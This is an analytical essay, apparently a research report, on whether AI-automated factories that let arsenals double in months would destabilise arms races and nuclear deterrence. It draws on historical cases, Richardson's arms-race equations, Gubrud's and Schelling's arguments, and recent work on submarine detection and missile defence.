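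The military options were unattractive. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs drew up a conventional bombing plan that needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed sending commandos. Kennedy asked whether the planes carrying them would be shot down, and said he did not want another operation like the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which was based more on hope than on realism.

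Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, then did the first detailed analysis. In October 1963 he concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. In a study of possible attacks finished in April 1964, he estimated that bombing would delay the programme by perhaps four or five years. He thought China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. He also warned that the United States might not know where all the important sites were.

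He was right about the sites. The plant at Baotou, which American analysts had mistaken for a plutonium reactor, prepared uranium, and the actual reactor was under construction elsewhere. The analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium from Baotou, but the first bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, a plant that Johnson himself had thought incomplete. In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that the test site would be ready within two months, but the CIA still expected no test before the end of the year because it believed China lacked the plutonium.

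President Johnson and his advisers decided on 15 September 1964 to let China's nuclear test happen unless the United States and China were already fighting. They approached the Soviet ambassador once more, but he treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. Burr and Richelson give several reasons for the decision, including Johnson's wish to avoid war with China over Vietnam. He was also weeks away from an election in which he presented himself as the peace candidate.

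Historians dispute how close Kennedy came to ordering an attack. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions as talk, and Lawrence Freedman argues that Kennedy had no specific action in mind. Burr and Richelson show that officials prepared a bombing plan and set up a group with Taiwan to study raids, but this does not establish that Kennedy would have given the order. Kennedy had feared that the test would lead China to attack its neighbours, but it did not, and State Department analysts had correctly predicted that China would be cautious.

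### What separated war from restraint

In the table, warning time runs from when rivals had clear evidence of a build-up until the new forces were due or war broke out.

| Build-up | Time to double | Warning time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian army, 1914–17 (planned) | About 6 years | About 3 years | Germany risked war in 1914 |
| Soviet aircraft production, 1930–40 | 2.8 years | About 10 years | Japan held back, Germany invaded in 1941 |
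| German aircraft production, 1933–39 | 1.3 years | About 4 years | Britain and France conceded and rearmed, Germany attacked in 1939 |
| American aircraft production, 1940–44 | 1.4 years | About 3 years | Japan attacked in 1941 |
| Soviet bomb, 1945–49 | Not applicable | 4 years | The United States held back |
| Chinese bomb, 1955–64 | Not applicable | Almost 4 years | The United States held back |

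The table shows no consistent link between doubling time and war. Russia's build-up was the slowest and helped cause a war, while Germany's was the fastest and did not provoke its rivals to attack.

The losses that rivals expected from a war better explain how they responded. American planners doubted in 1949 that bombing would defeat the Soviet Union, and in 1963 that it could destroy the Chinese nuclear programme without wider fighting. British ministers expected terrible losses from air attack. German generals in 1914 thought they could still win quickly. Japan is the exception, because its leaders expected heavy losses and chose war anyway.

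Japan's leaders were unusually confident about when the American navy would grow stronger, because Congress had published its shipbuilding plans and anyone could estimate when the ships would be finished. German generals were similarly confident that Russia would complete its rearmament by 1917. American officials could not agree on when China would test a bomb or how much it would matter, which made an attack harder to justify. Confident forecasts could still be wrong, as Germany's was when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941.

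Governments that showed restraint usually had an alternative to war. Britain could build fighters and radar stations, and the United States could rely on its much larger nuclear arsenal to deter China. Germany in 1914 had only one dependable ally and doubted that it could keep up with Russia and France together. Japan could have withdrawn from China, which would have been far less damaging than the war it chose, but its leaders refused to consider it.

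Domestic politics shaped that choice as much as strategy did. No Japanese cabinet could survive without the army's cooperation, so the army could block a withdrawal. Elections discouraged the use of force in France in 1936 and in the United States in 1964. But American officials had seriously considered striking China, with Kennedy's encouragement, so these cases do not show that democracies always wait.

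Japan in 1941 is probably the most worrying precedent for a rapid power transition. Its leaders had a credible forecast that Japan would decline rapidly and only a few years to act, and they refused the only settlement they were offered. A declining nuclear power would expect a more destructive war than Japan did, and might be less certain how much its rival's factories could produce.

### How far the cases can be trusted

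These six episodes are famous because they led to wars or nearly did, so they cannot show how often states respond peacefully. Adding less dramatic cases, such as Britain's acceptance of American naval growth around 1900, would make restraint look more common, while adding Israel's air strikes on nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 would do the same for preventive attack. The six episodes also influenced each other. For example, Japan might not have attacked in 1941 if Germany had not already conquered much of Europe.

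Researchers can make almost any outcome fit one of the four explanations, and there are few cases to test them against. Leaders may also have talked about closing windows of opportunity to justify wars they wanted for other reasons. This is a particular problem with Hitler, who had written about conquering land in the east long before he had an army capable of it.

None of the build-ups involved production that could replicate itself. Germany and the United States expanded partly by hiring the unemployed and converting existing factories, which could not continue indefinitely. American aircraft production grew by 80 percent in 1943 but by only 12 percent in 1944. A rival that survived the surge could expect production to level off.

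Soviet industrialisation is the closest precedent, because the early plans put much of the country's investment into steelworks and machinery that could equip more factories. The new factories also needed workers, so the Soviet Union moved millions of peasants into towns. Even with that labour and a government willing to let people starve, steel production took about six years to double. Doubling it every year would require machines that could do the work those peasants did in the factories, run by AI that does not yet exist.

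## How would arms races change if arsenals could double in months?

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, began during that war to describe arms races in equations. In his model, two hostile states each add weapons in response to the other's. If x is the first state's level of arms and y is the second's, then:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

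The left side of the first equation is the rate at which the first state's arms grow. The term ky is that state's reaction to its rival's arms, ax is what Richardson called fatigue, the burden of the arms it already has, and g stands for grievances that would make it arm even against a weak rival. The second equation has the same three terms for the second state. Both arsenals settle at a steady level if ab is greater than kl, and grow without limit if ab is smaller.

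Suppose k and l are both 0.3 a year, a and b are both 0.5, and g and h are both 10. Then ab (0.25) is greater than kl (0.09), and each arsenal settles at 50. If automated factories make weapons so much cheaper that a and b fall to 0.2, ab drops to 0.04, which is less than kl, and both arsenals grow without limit. Each grows from 50 to about 150 in five years and to about 310 in ten.

Even in this runaway race, arsenals grow slowly. If weapons cost nothing, a and b would be zero, but the arsenals would still take about 1.6 years to double from 50 to 100, because states in this example react only gradually to each other's arms. Later doublings would take longer, approaching 2.3 years each. For arsenals to double in months, states would also have to order and build weapons much faster. They could hardly sustain that pace without AI that can replace human labour, which does not yet exist.

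### Cheaper weapons and faster factories

Cost and speed have different effects in Richardson's model. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that a and b can stand for fatigue, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a state adjusts its arsenal to the level it wants. On this last interpretation, the first equation becomes

dx/dt = s × (βy + c − x)

where s is the speed of adjustment, β is how many weapons the state wants for each one its rival has, and c is the number it wants whatever its rival does. With s at 0.5, β at 0.6 and c at 20, this is the stable race from the first example. If factories worked ten times as fast, s would be 5. Both arsenals would still settle at 50, but they would get there ten times sooner.

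If each state wanted 1.2 weapons for every one its rival had, both arsenals would grow without limit, eventually doubling about every seven years with slow factories and about every eight months with fast ones. Fast production alone therefore doesn't make a race unstable in this model. The danger is that governments would be tempted to aim for superiority once cheap weapons made it affordable.

More competitors would also make a race harder to stop. Smith notes that three states can be unstable together even when each pair would be stable alone. Suppose each state has a fatigue factor of 0.5 and reacts to each rival with a strength of 0.3. Any two would settle down, but with all three arming, each state reacts to its two rivals with a combined strength of 0.6, which exceeds its fatigue factor. If automation let small states become serious military powers, as Binder expects, such races might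 become more common.

Richardson said that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914 and took the exponential growth in that spending as support. But spending could have grown that way for purely domestic reasons, such as pressure from arms manufacturers, or because both sides were reacting to a third party. Smith concludes that data on military spending provide limited evidence for a stable relationship of this kind. India and Pakistan seemed to fit the model between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

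The equations also assume that resources are unlimited and that weapons don't get cheaper as more are made. The economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argued in 1999 that military technologies with increasing returns, in which output grows faster than the resources put in, would make Richardson's approach obsolete. According to Smith, they expected such a race to have several possible resting points, so arms control might move two states from a high level of arms to a low one. They also expected increasing returns to strengthen whichever state already dominated a technology and push its rivals towards other methods, such as terrorism. Automated arms production might have increasing returns if robots became cheaper as factories made more of them.

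### The cost of responding late

The states in Richardson's model react to each other continuously, but real governments have to notice a build-up, agree on a response and convert their factories. The economist Thomas Schelling thought this delay would be most dangerous in a world with few weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005, first published in 1960), he argued that arms races might become more violent if they started from lower levels, because cheating would bring a larger advantage. He thought Americans had stayed calm about the Sputnik satellite in 1957 because they already had so many weapons that no single Soviet achievement could upset the balance.

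Suppose two states each have 100 weapons and one secretly starts to build more. It makes 10 in the first month and doubles its output every month. In the fourth month, its arsenal grows to more than twice the size of its rival's. If each state had started with 10,000 weapons, the same programme would put it only 6 percent ahead after six months. But even if the rival then started an identical programme, the first state would still reach a two-to-one advantage about ten months after it began building. A large arsenal gives a state more time to respond, but much less than its size suggests if production keeps doubling.

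Schelling argued in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) that countries that had given up nuclear weapons would keep plans to rebuild them quickly and to attack each other's nuclear facilities. If a major war seemed likely, each government would have to assume that the others were already rearming. The first to finish a few weapons might use them on its enemies' facilities, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. It could describe all of this as self-defence. Schelling thought both sides might also agree to rebuild small arsenals together under inspection, but he thought this unlikely.

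Schelling was writing about bombs, a few of which can decide a war. With conventional weapons, the first state to rearm would need a large lead in numbers, and the size of its lead would depend on how long its rival took to respond. If both arsenals start at the same size and grow at the same rate once rearmament begins on each side, the lead doubles with each doubling time that the rival waits, as it does for a head start in automation. A state that responds six months late faces a lead of 1.4 to 1 if arsenals double every year, and 64 to 1 if they double every month. Schelling's 1960 essay gave the example of two states that each felt safe as long as the other had less than twice as many missiles. Such a state can wait only one doubling time before responding, which might be a year or a month.

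A government that has prepared can respond in a month, but in the historical cases even well-informed governments took much longer. France needed to mobilise before it could act in the Rhineland, and American officials debated the Chinese nuclear programme for almost four years. Governments that slow would have difficulty keeping up with a rival whose arsenal doubled every year, and they could not catch up with one whose arsenal doubled every month unless they had authorised a response in advance.

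*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds the same effect in a model of AI companies that agree to slow down for safety. The companies see each other's progress only after a lag. A longer lag makes breaking the agreement more attractive, because a company that does so can build a larger lead before its rivals respond. For states, the temptation to cheat probably depends on the lag relative to the doubling time. A six-month lag did little to tempt states to cheat when arsenals took three years to double.

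### Gubrud's argument

The physicist Mark Gubrud applied this reasoning to self-replicating factories in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, long before the recent work on an industrial explosion. American military planners at the time expected precision weapons and better sensors to give the United States lasting superiority. Gubrud thought they were imagining an enemy who couldn't match their technology, and he asked instead what would happen between rivals that were about equal.

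Gubrud had two technologies in mind. One was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines called assemblers would build products atom by atom, including more assemblers. The other was AI that could do any job in industry or war that needs human intelligence. He thought people had limited arms production during the Cold War more than materials or technology had, because people get tired, make mistakes and resist being sent into senseless wars. AI would remove this limit, and he pointed out that a fully automated production system could in principle reproduce itself.

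Gubrud suggested that assemblers might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. They could multiply for a few hours, until they ran short of materials or energy, and then build the weapons, all in as little as a day. He expected conventional factories run by AI to reproduce much more slowly but to create essentially the same dangers.

The first danger Gubrud described was a race to start building. Each generation of factories that a state missed would leave it at a disadvantage of roughly two to one, and he thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a surprise attack to succeed. So no state could safely let a hostile rival build alone. The race would slow only when both sides began to run out of matter and energy, and they would then try to seize more from disputed places such as the oceans and space.

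He did not expect states to leave such capacity unused for long. They might begin cautiously, but others would notice and respond, and increases that cost so little would be hard to resist. States would also never be exactly equal, and one that knew its technology or resources were slightly worse might start building secretly to gain an early lead, then feel it had to use that lead before it disappeared. An established power that saw a rival catching up quickly might attack first.

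The second danger would come after the build-up, once large forces were close together. In the open sea and in space, neither side could keep the other out, so their machines would mix. A state could order all its machines to attack the nearest enemy machines simultaneously. The victim's machines might be programmed to fight back, but the warning would take time to reach them. As the forces grew, opposing machines would be closer together, so the attack would take less time. Eight times as many machines in the same volume of sea would be about half as far apart. The advantage of striking first would therefore grow with the build-up. Gubrud thought land borders would be dangerous for similar reasons, although missiles would still need some time to reach their targets.

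He doubted that one state would get far enough ahead to disarm everyone else, because he expected several countries to develop the technology at about the same time. But he thought the fear of such a lead was the strongest reason to expect an arms race. He expected large nuclear arsenals to remain a strong deterrent for some time, and thought settlements deep in space might eventually shelter forces that could survive an attack. He compared the transition to the years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when ballistic missiles cut warning times to minutes. He proposed transparency and limits on weapons in space, and ultimately an international security system, because he didn't think armed rivals could stay at peace with such technology.

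The pressure to start a build-up first depends heavily on the speed Gubrud assumed. If assemblers copied themselves every fifteen minutes, a state that responded an hour late would face a lead of 16 to 1. Factories that doubled every year would take four years to create the same gap. Governments would have time to see a rival's build-up and copy it, so most would probably not feel forced to start one at the first rumour. Gubrud's claim that AI-run factories would create essentially the same dangers is therefore too strong for an economy like the one in Binder's basic calculation. It becomes more convincing as doubling times fall below the time a government needs to react.

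His argument about forces in close contact depends less on how fast arsenals grow. Two navies that filled the same waters with armed drones over ten years would have the same incentive to strike first as two that did so in ten months, although they would have more time to agree on rules for keeping apart. The argument depends on small machines being able to find and destroy each other almost at once, and it leaves out simple precautions, such as keeping most forces at home and accepting the loss of the ones at sea.

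### Molecular manufacturing and its critics

Mike Treder, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, later reached similar conclusions about molecular manufacturing in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005). He imagined portable machines that could make their own weight in products every day. Designers could build and test new weapons cheaply, and factories could then produce huge numbers of a good design overnight. Treder thought more countries would acquire these machines than had acquired nuclear weapons, and that the machines would be harder to track than nuclear programmes. He acknowledged that uncertainty about an adversary's strength might encourage caution, but thought it could also increase the temptation to strike first.

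Treder also worried that countries would stop needing each other. If every state could make what it wanted from local materials, it would lose less by quarrelling with its trading partners. This is less likely with today's kind of automated factory, which would still need chips, ores and machine tools from abroad. A state that depended on those imports would have a reason to avoid war, though it might also have a reason to seize the suppliers.

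An earlier scenario from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, describes how allies could slide into such a race. Japan builds the first molecular assembler and keeps the details secret for commercial reasons. Europe and the United States build their own and do the same. Military planners then discover many ways for the leading country to disarm all the others, while defences look possible but unlikely to be ready in time. The countries are not especially hostile at the start, and the race results mainly from trade disputes and secrecy. The scenario is fictional, but commercial secrecy about AI could plausibly have a similar effect.

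Treder and Phoenix, in *Small Machines, Big Choices*, list a fast-moving arms race that leads to global war among the risks of nanotechnology. They treat the time needed to develop it as a major unknown. In 2001 the chemist Richard Smalley argued that assemblers, the atom-placing machines K. Eric Drexler had proposed, could not work as described because their tools would be too bulky and would stick to the atoms. Drexler replied that living cells already contain molecular machines that build things. A mailing-list post from the Institute for Global Futures Research (2000) criticized writers who described what nanotechnology would do instead of what it might do, and noted that people in 1950 had expected household robots by 1970.

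Nobody has yet built a general-purpose assembler, so the sceptics have been right so far about timing, and the idea that arsenals could be built overnight has very weak support. The case for doubling times of months doesn't depend on assemblers, because Binder's estimates are based on existing or past production methods. But it does depend on AI and robots that can do nearly all the work, and confident forecasts about household robots went wrong for a related reason.

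A race could begin before the technology works. Gubrud expected one to start once governments thought a project of about five years could achieve molecular manufacturing. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about superintelligence, arguing that the mere possibility of very rapid progress could set off an arms race. They cite the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. States that expected an industrial explosion could likewise stockpile chips and machine tools years before any factory ran without human workers.

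### Races in numbers and races in technology

The political scientist Samuel Huntington would probably have found Gubrud's race especially dangerous because it is over numbers of weapons. In *Arms Races: Prerequisites and Results* (1958), Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which states build more of the same weapons, from qualitative ones, in which they develop new kinds. He thought quantitative races were more likely to end in war because they require ever more money and recruits. Governments have to stir up public hostility to justify this burden, which eventually makes settling the race by war look attractive. A qualitative race occupies a small number of scientists and engineers, and each new weapon gives the side behind a chance to start again on equal terms.

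Automation would weaken Huntington's main reason for fearing quantitative races, since robots would do the work and the public would bear less of the burden. But that burden is also what stops a race in Richardson's model. If it disappeared, voters might hardly notice a build-up that they would once have resisted. Huntington also believed that war was most likely early in a race, before the two sides had got used to each other. A build-up completed in a year might give them no time to adjust.

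AI might speed up arms races in both quantity and quality at once. If new designs appeared every few months, a lead in numbers would matter less, because a state with ten thousand drones might find most of them useless against a better model. A government that understood this might build a smaller stockpile and keep its factories flexible, though under pressure it might build a large stockpile as well.

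Huntington also thought that in an arms race, the two states concentrate their grievances on each other and mass forces instead of manoeuvring diplomatically (quoted in FAS 1987, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists). These changes probably take time, so a very short race could leave less hostility behind than the Cold War did, provided it ended without a war.

In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (1984), Intriligator and Brito argued that an arms race could make war less likely if it took both sides from small arsenals to large ones, because each could then retaliate after an attack. They also argued that disarmament could make war more likely.

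Suppose a state is safe if at least 200 of its weapons would survive an attack, and each weapon an attacker fires destroys half a weapon on average. If two rival states have 100 weapons each, only 50 of either state's weapons would survive, so each is tempted to attack. If they have 1,000 each, 500 would survive and both are safe. A state with 1,000 weapons stays safe until its rival has more than 1,600.

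Fast growth could help here by shortening the period of danger. Two states that started with 100 weapons each and grew together would be safe once they had 400 each, which would take two years if arsenals doubled every year and only two months if they doubled every month. They would have to grow almost in step, though. With monthly doubling, a state that started two months late would still have 100 weapons when its rival had 400, and the rival could destroy them all. The larger arsenals of 1,000 would survive a six-month delay with yearly doubling, when the rival's lead would be 1.4 to 1, but not with monthly doubling, when it would be 64 to 1.

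Intriligator and Brito had nuclear missiles in mind, and large numbers of drones or tanks may not deter in the same way. A conventional force that survives a surprise attack might be too small to win the war or to make the attacker regret attacking. Whether nuclear forces would still deter an attack during a rapid conventional build-up depends on whether they could survive one.

### How attack and defence scale

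In the example above, each attacking weapon destroys half a weapon, however many there are. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe drop that kind of assumption in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), which examines who benefits if the attacker and the defender both invest much more. Their simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks suggest that more investment favours the attacker while both sides have little, and the defender once both have a lot. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

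A border with 100 sections illustrates the idea, although it is simpler than their models. Each defending unit can close one section, and each attacking unit picks a section at random and gets through if no defender is there. Both forces grow at the same rate, with ten defenders for every attacker.

| Defending units | Attacking units | Chance that at least one attacker gets through |
|---|---|---|
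| 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 50 | 5 | 97% |
| 90 | 9 | 61% |
| 100 | 10 | 0% |

At low numbers, extra attackers matter more because the defence has many gaps. Near 100 units, the defender closes the last gaps and extra attackers achieve nothing. If real borders worked this way, an industrial explosion could make invasion easier for a while and then much harder. Two states that built up together might pass quickly through the stage when invasion is easier.

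The result depends on what the attacker is trying to do. If attackers massed all their units against one section, a single defender there would not stop them. Air attack scales differently too. Suppose interceptors stop 90 percent of incoming drones at any scale. If a state launches 10 drones, one gets through on average, and if it launches 1,000 against a hundred times as many interceptors, 100 get through. A country may have only a few dozen critical power stations, so more production on both sides would favour the attacker unless the defender could also disperse its targets or put them underground.

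The attacker's technology can also make existing defences less effective. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) measures this for AI in cybersecurity by dividing the attacker's benefit from an extra unit of investment by the defender's. When this ratio is above one, the attacker gains more from each extra unit. Part of the ratio reflects how much offensive AI erodes existing defensive AI, so that part is zero when the defender has none and grows as the defender relies on it more. For example, if each extra unit of attack makes every unit of defence 2 percent less effective and the defender has 30 units, the erosion adds 0.6 to the ratio, enough to raise it from 0.7 to 1.3.

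This result concerns computer networks, and *The Adversarial Discount* treats the ratio as a local measure that doesn't by itself determine who wins. But a similar erosion happens in drone warfare when one side learns to jam the other's signals. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result therefore gives some reason to expect very large forces to favour defenders on land, but it offers little reassurance to states that fear missiles, drones or cyberattacks. It also doesn't help a state that responds late, because it assumes that both sides increase their investment together.

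### Uncertainty about capacity

In many arms races, states have built up partly in response to weapons they wrongly believed their rivals had. Schelling warned in a 1960 essay that a state that couldn't see its rival's missiles would overestimate the gap between them and build more in response, and that its rival would then do the same. He thought each side might be safe with a modest arsenal if both knew what the other had and was producing.

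A state that knows its rival's stockpile may still know little about how many more weapons the rival could make and how soon. Schelling raised this problem in 1976, when he asked whether India had the bomb. He argued that the important question was whether India had the people, laboratories and equipment to build one. He compared this capacity to the Swiss army, which hardly existed from day to day but could assemble almost at once. He thought the useful answer was a schedule showing how many weapons a government could have by what date.

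Suppose state A has 1,000 drones and makes 50 a month. State B has 100 and makes none, but it has automated car factories. It needs two months to convert them, makes 100 drones in the third month, and doubles its output every month after that.

| | Today | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A's drones | 1,000 | 1,150 | 1,300 | 1,450 |
| State B's drones | 100 | 200 | 1,600 | 12,800 |

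An accurate count of every drone today would show A to be ten times as strong, but it would be a poor guide to a war that started six months later.

Uncertainty about how fast a rival can build weapons also compounds over time, while uncertainty about its current stockpile stays the same in proportion to the arsenal. Suppose intelligence agencies estimate that a rival has 1,000 weapons and are wrong by at most 20 percent. The true number is between 800 and 1,200, and if the arsenal grows at a known rate, the high estimate stays one and a half times the low one. Now suppose the agencies know that the rival has exactly 1,000 weapons but can't tell whether its arsenal will double every year or every six months. After one year the rival will have either 2,000 or 4,000 weapons. After three years it will have either 8,000 or 64,000, an eightfold difference.

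This uncertainty alone could make a stable race unstable. Suppose each state wants at least half as many weapons as its rival. If both can count accurately, β is 0.5 in the version of Richardson's model with a speed of adjustment, and the arsenals level off. If each fears that the other may soon have four times as many weapons as it can see, it will want two for every one it counts. That raises β to 2, and both arsenals grow without limit even though neither state wants superiority.

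Satellites can count factories, but they can't show how fast a factory could switch from cars to drones, because that depends on software and stocks of parts. A state might try to deter others from arming by revealing its capacity. Schelling thought that in a disarmed world, former nuclear powers might make it known that they would answer any rearmament at once. But he also expected intelligence agencies to make locating an enemy's production sites their highest priority, because those sites would be the first targets. A state that opened its factories to reassure a rival would therefore also show the rival where to strike.

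## Would nuclear deterrence survive a rapid conventional build-up?

In Kreps and colleagues' collection, James Fearon explains how nuclear weapons weakened the link between wealth and security. An army once had to defeat another army before it could reach the cities behind it, but a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities even while its own army is losing. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which no state could safely invade even though it has a tiny economy and less than half as many people as South Korea.

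Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker state may win such a crisis if it cares more about the outcome. A richer rival could conquer a nuclear state safely only if it could destroy, intercept or disable nearly all of that state's nuclear weapons. Automated factories might make the necessary sensors, drones and interceptors in numbers that nobody can afford today, but the factories would need AI that can replace human labour, which does not yet exist.

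### What a secure second strike requires

To retaliate after an attack, a state needs weapons that still work, a way to order their use, and warheads that can get past the attacker's defences. The United States divides its weapons among underground silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, while Britain relies on submarines alone. An attacker knows where the silos are but needs an almost direct hit to destroy one. Submarines and trucks are easy to destroy, but the attacker would have to find them first, which is hard.

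How many weapons must survive to deter an attack depends on how much damage the attacker would accept. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and national security, described two views in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. Supporters of damage limitation, which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. If these supporters are right, a build-up could give a state more bargaining power long before the state could disarm a rival.

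*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly". A state with subnuclear dominance can subdue its rivals with advanced non-nuclear weapons but cannot stop them from retaliating with nuclear ones, whereas a state with a strategic monopoly can also prevent nuclear retaliation. Mass production of drones and conventional missiles could plausibly lead to subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would require defeating every part of a rival's nuclear force at nearly the same time.

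### Finding missiles and submarines

Bombers parked in the open are the easiest targets. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled cheap drones deep into Russia and damaged long-range bombers at several airfields, including types that can carry nuclear weapons. But bombers are only a small part of Russia's ability to retaliate.

Submarines are much harder to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Sound travels further, but the ocean distorts it and background noise drowns it out. Winter-Levy says that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a state with a large lead in AI could afford enough satellites to spot submarines and enough underwater drones to follow them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*,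 retired Lieutenant General John Shanahan warns that AI able to locate submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it could retaliate.

Mass production could supply the enormous number of drones needed to watch even part of an ocean for submarines, but other difficulties would remain. Winter-Levy points out that today's underwater drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing themselves. A state would also have to place some of its sensors in waters where its rival could sabotage them, and the rival could jam signals or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

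AI is probably better suited to finding missiles on trucks, since it can search satellite images much faster than people can. But crews can hide launchers in tunnels and under bridges, move them at night and build decoys. Lalwani notes that they can also cover roads with netting. These measures are cheap, and the rival can use them even if its AI is worse than the leader's.

The attacker's main problem is that it has to find almost all of its rival's nuclear launchers and submarines at once. Suppose the rival has 10 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 110 is 0.99 to the power of 110, or about 33 percent. For a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need about a 99.9 percent chance against each target. A single submarine can carry as many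 as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy, so one miss could be disastrous.

In practice, the attempts would not be independent. A breakthrough in sensors might expose every submarine, making complete success more likely than calculated here, but a single countermeasure the attacker had not noticed could hide them all.

### Intercepting the warheads that survive

Missile defence could make up for an incomplete first strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes, suggests that robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for every missile a rival has. Suppose 200 warheads survive the strike and the rival launches all of them. If a defence stops each warhead with probability p, independently of the others, then:

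average number that get through = 200 × (1 − p)

chance that at least one gets through = 1 − p^200

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Average number that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 2 | 87% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 2% |

No existing defence comes close to stopping 99 percent of the warheads in a large attack. A state could in principle reach that level by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, four of them stop a warhead 99.2 percent of the time and seven stop it 99.98 percent of the time. Firing seven at each of the 200 warheads would take 1,400 interceptors and reduce the chance that at least one warhead gets through to about 4 percent. An automated industry could presumably make that many.

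Decoys quickly raise the number of interceptors needed. If every warhead travels with ten decoys that the defence cannot tell apart from it, the defence has to stop 2,200 objects and needs 15,400 interceptors. If the interceptors were in low orbit, the total would have to be many times larger, because they would circle the Earth and only a small share would be within reach of a launch at any moment.

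Pimpale thinks AI could make such numbers affordable. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender has to spend more than the attacker. That would reverse if the state that leads in AI could make interceptors for $100,000. But this is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware only about tenfold by the mid-2030s. An interceptor would then cost as much as a missile, and a state that fired seven at each warhead would still have to spend more than its rival, unless each missile carried only one warhead and cost much more than he assumes.

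A leading state with a much larger economy could afford to outspend its rival, but its defences would still have to work. Building more interceptors reduces the risk from random misses but not from a mistake that affects all of them. If there is a 5 percent chance that the rival's decoys fool every sensor, the defence has at least about a 5 percent chance of failing, however many interceptors the state builds.

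Finding weapons and intercepting them are much more effective together. Suppose the rival has 400 warheads and the defence stops each one that is launched with 99 percent probability. A strike that destroys half of the warheads leaves the 200 in the table, and the chance that at least one gets through is 87 percent. A strike that destroys 95 percent leaves 20, which reduces that chance to 18 percent. A leader might be tempted to take that risk in a desperate war. But if the leader also thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the defence will stop only 90 percent of warheads, the overall risk doubles to about 36 percent. Fearon emphasises this kind of uncertainty, since nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's entire nuclear force.

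### Disabling command systems

A state might also prevent retaliation by blocking the order to retaliate. The American command network consists of more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that autonomous weapons could attack command systems very quickly. Mass-produced drones and missiles could strike many radars and antennas at once, but they would be of little use against the deepest bunkers. Winter-Levy mentions bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit from a nuclear weapon.

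Cyberattacks are harder to assess, and they depend more on software than on factories. They might delay a launch order long enough for the attacker to find more launchers. The attacker would have to enter the network beforehand and stay there undetected, and it could not test its plan on the real system without seeming to start a war. Fearon expects states to respond by isolating their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks.

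Even destroying the entire command system might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or the Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements protect deterrence against a successful strike, but they can make an accident more dangerous.

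### Whether AI could end mutual deterrence

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending, because American weapons had become much more accurate and Russian forces had decayed. In 2017 they added that better sensors were making it harder to hide weapons. Pimpale also draws on their finding that accurate missiles could destroy silos with small warheads that produce little fallout. He thinks this could reduce a first strike's death toll from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral barrier to attempting one.

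Their critics reply that states hiding weapons have usually adapted faster than the states hunting for them expected, as the forum post *AI and ISR* reports. The United States has not tried to disarm a major nuclear power since 2006, but this shows little about whether it could, because leaders may also hold back for moral and political reasons, as they did when it had a nuclear monopoly. China's response is more informative. It put many of its weapons in new silos as it expanded its arsenal, which suggests that it took the danger seriously and had ways to reduce it.

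Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani all expect deterrence to hold. They argue that the attacker must solve every problem at once without a test, while the rival only has to create enough doubt. Fearon also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from so many sensors may be computationally intractable even for a superintelligent machine. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Coates concludes in a forthcoming paper, which Patell and Guest summarise, that technical conditions make a state unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage even if it alone had powerful AI.

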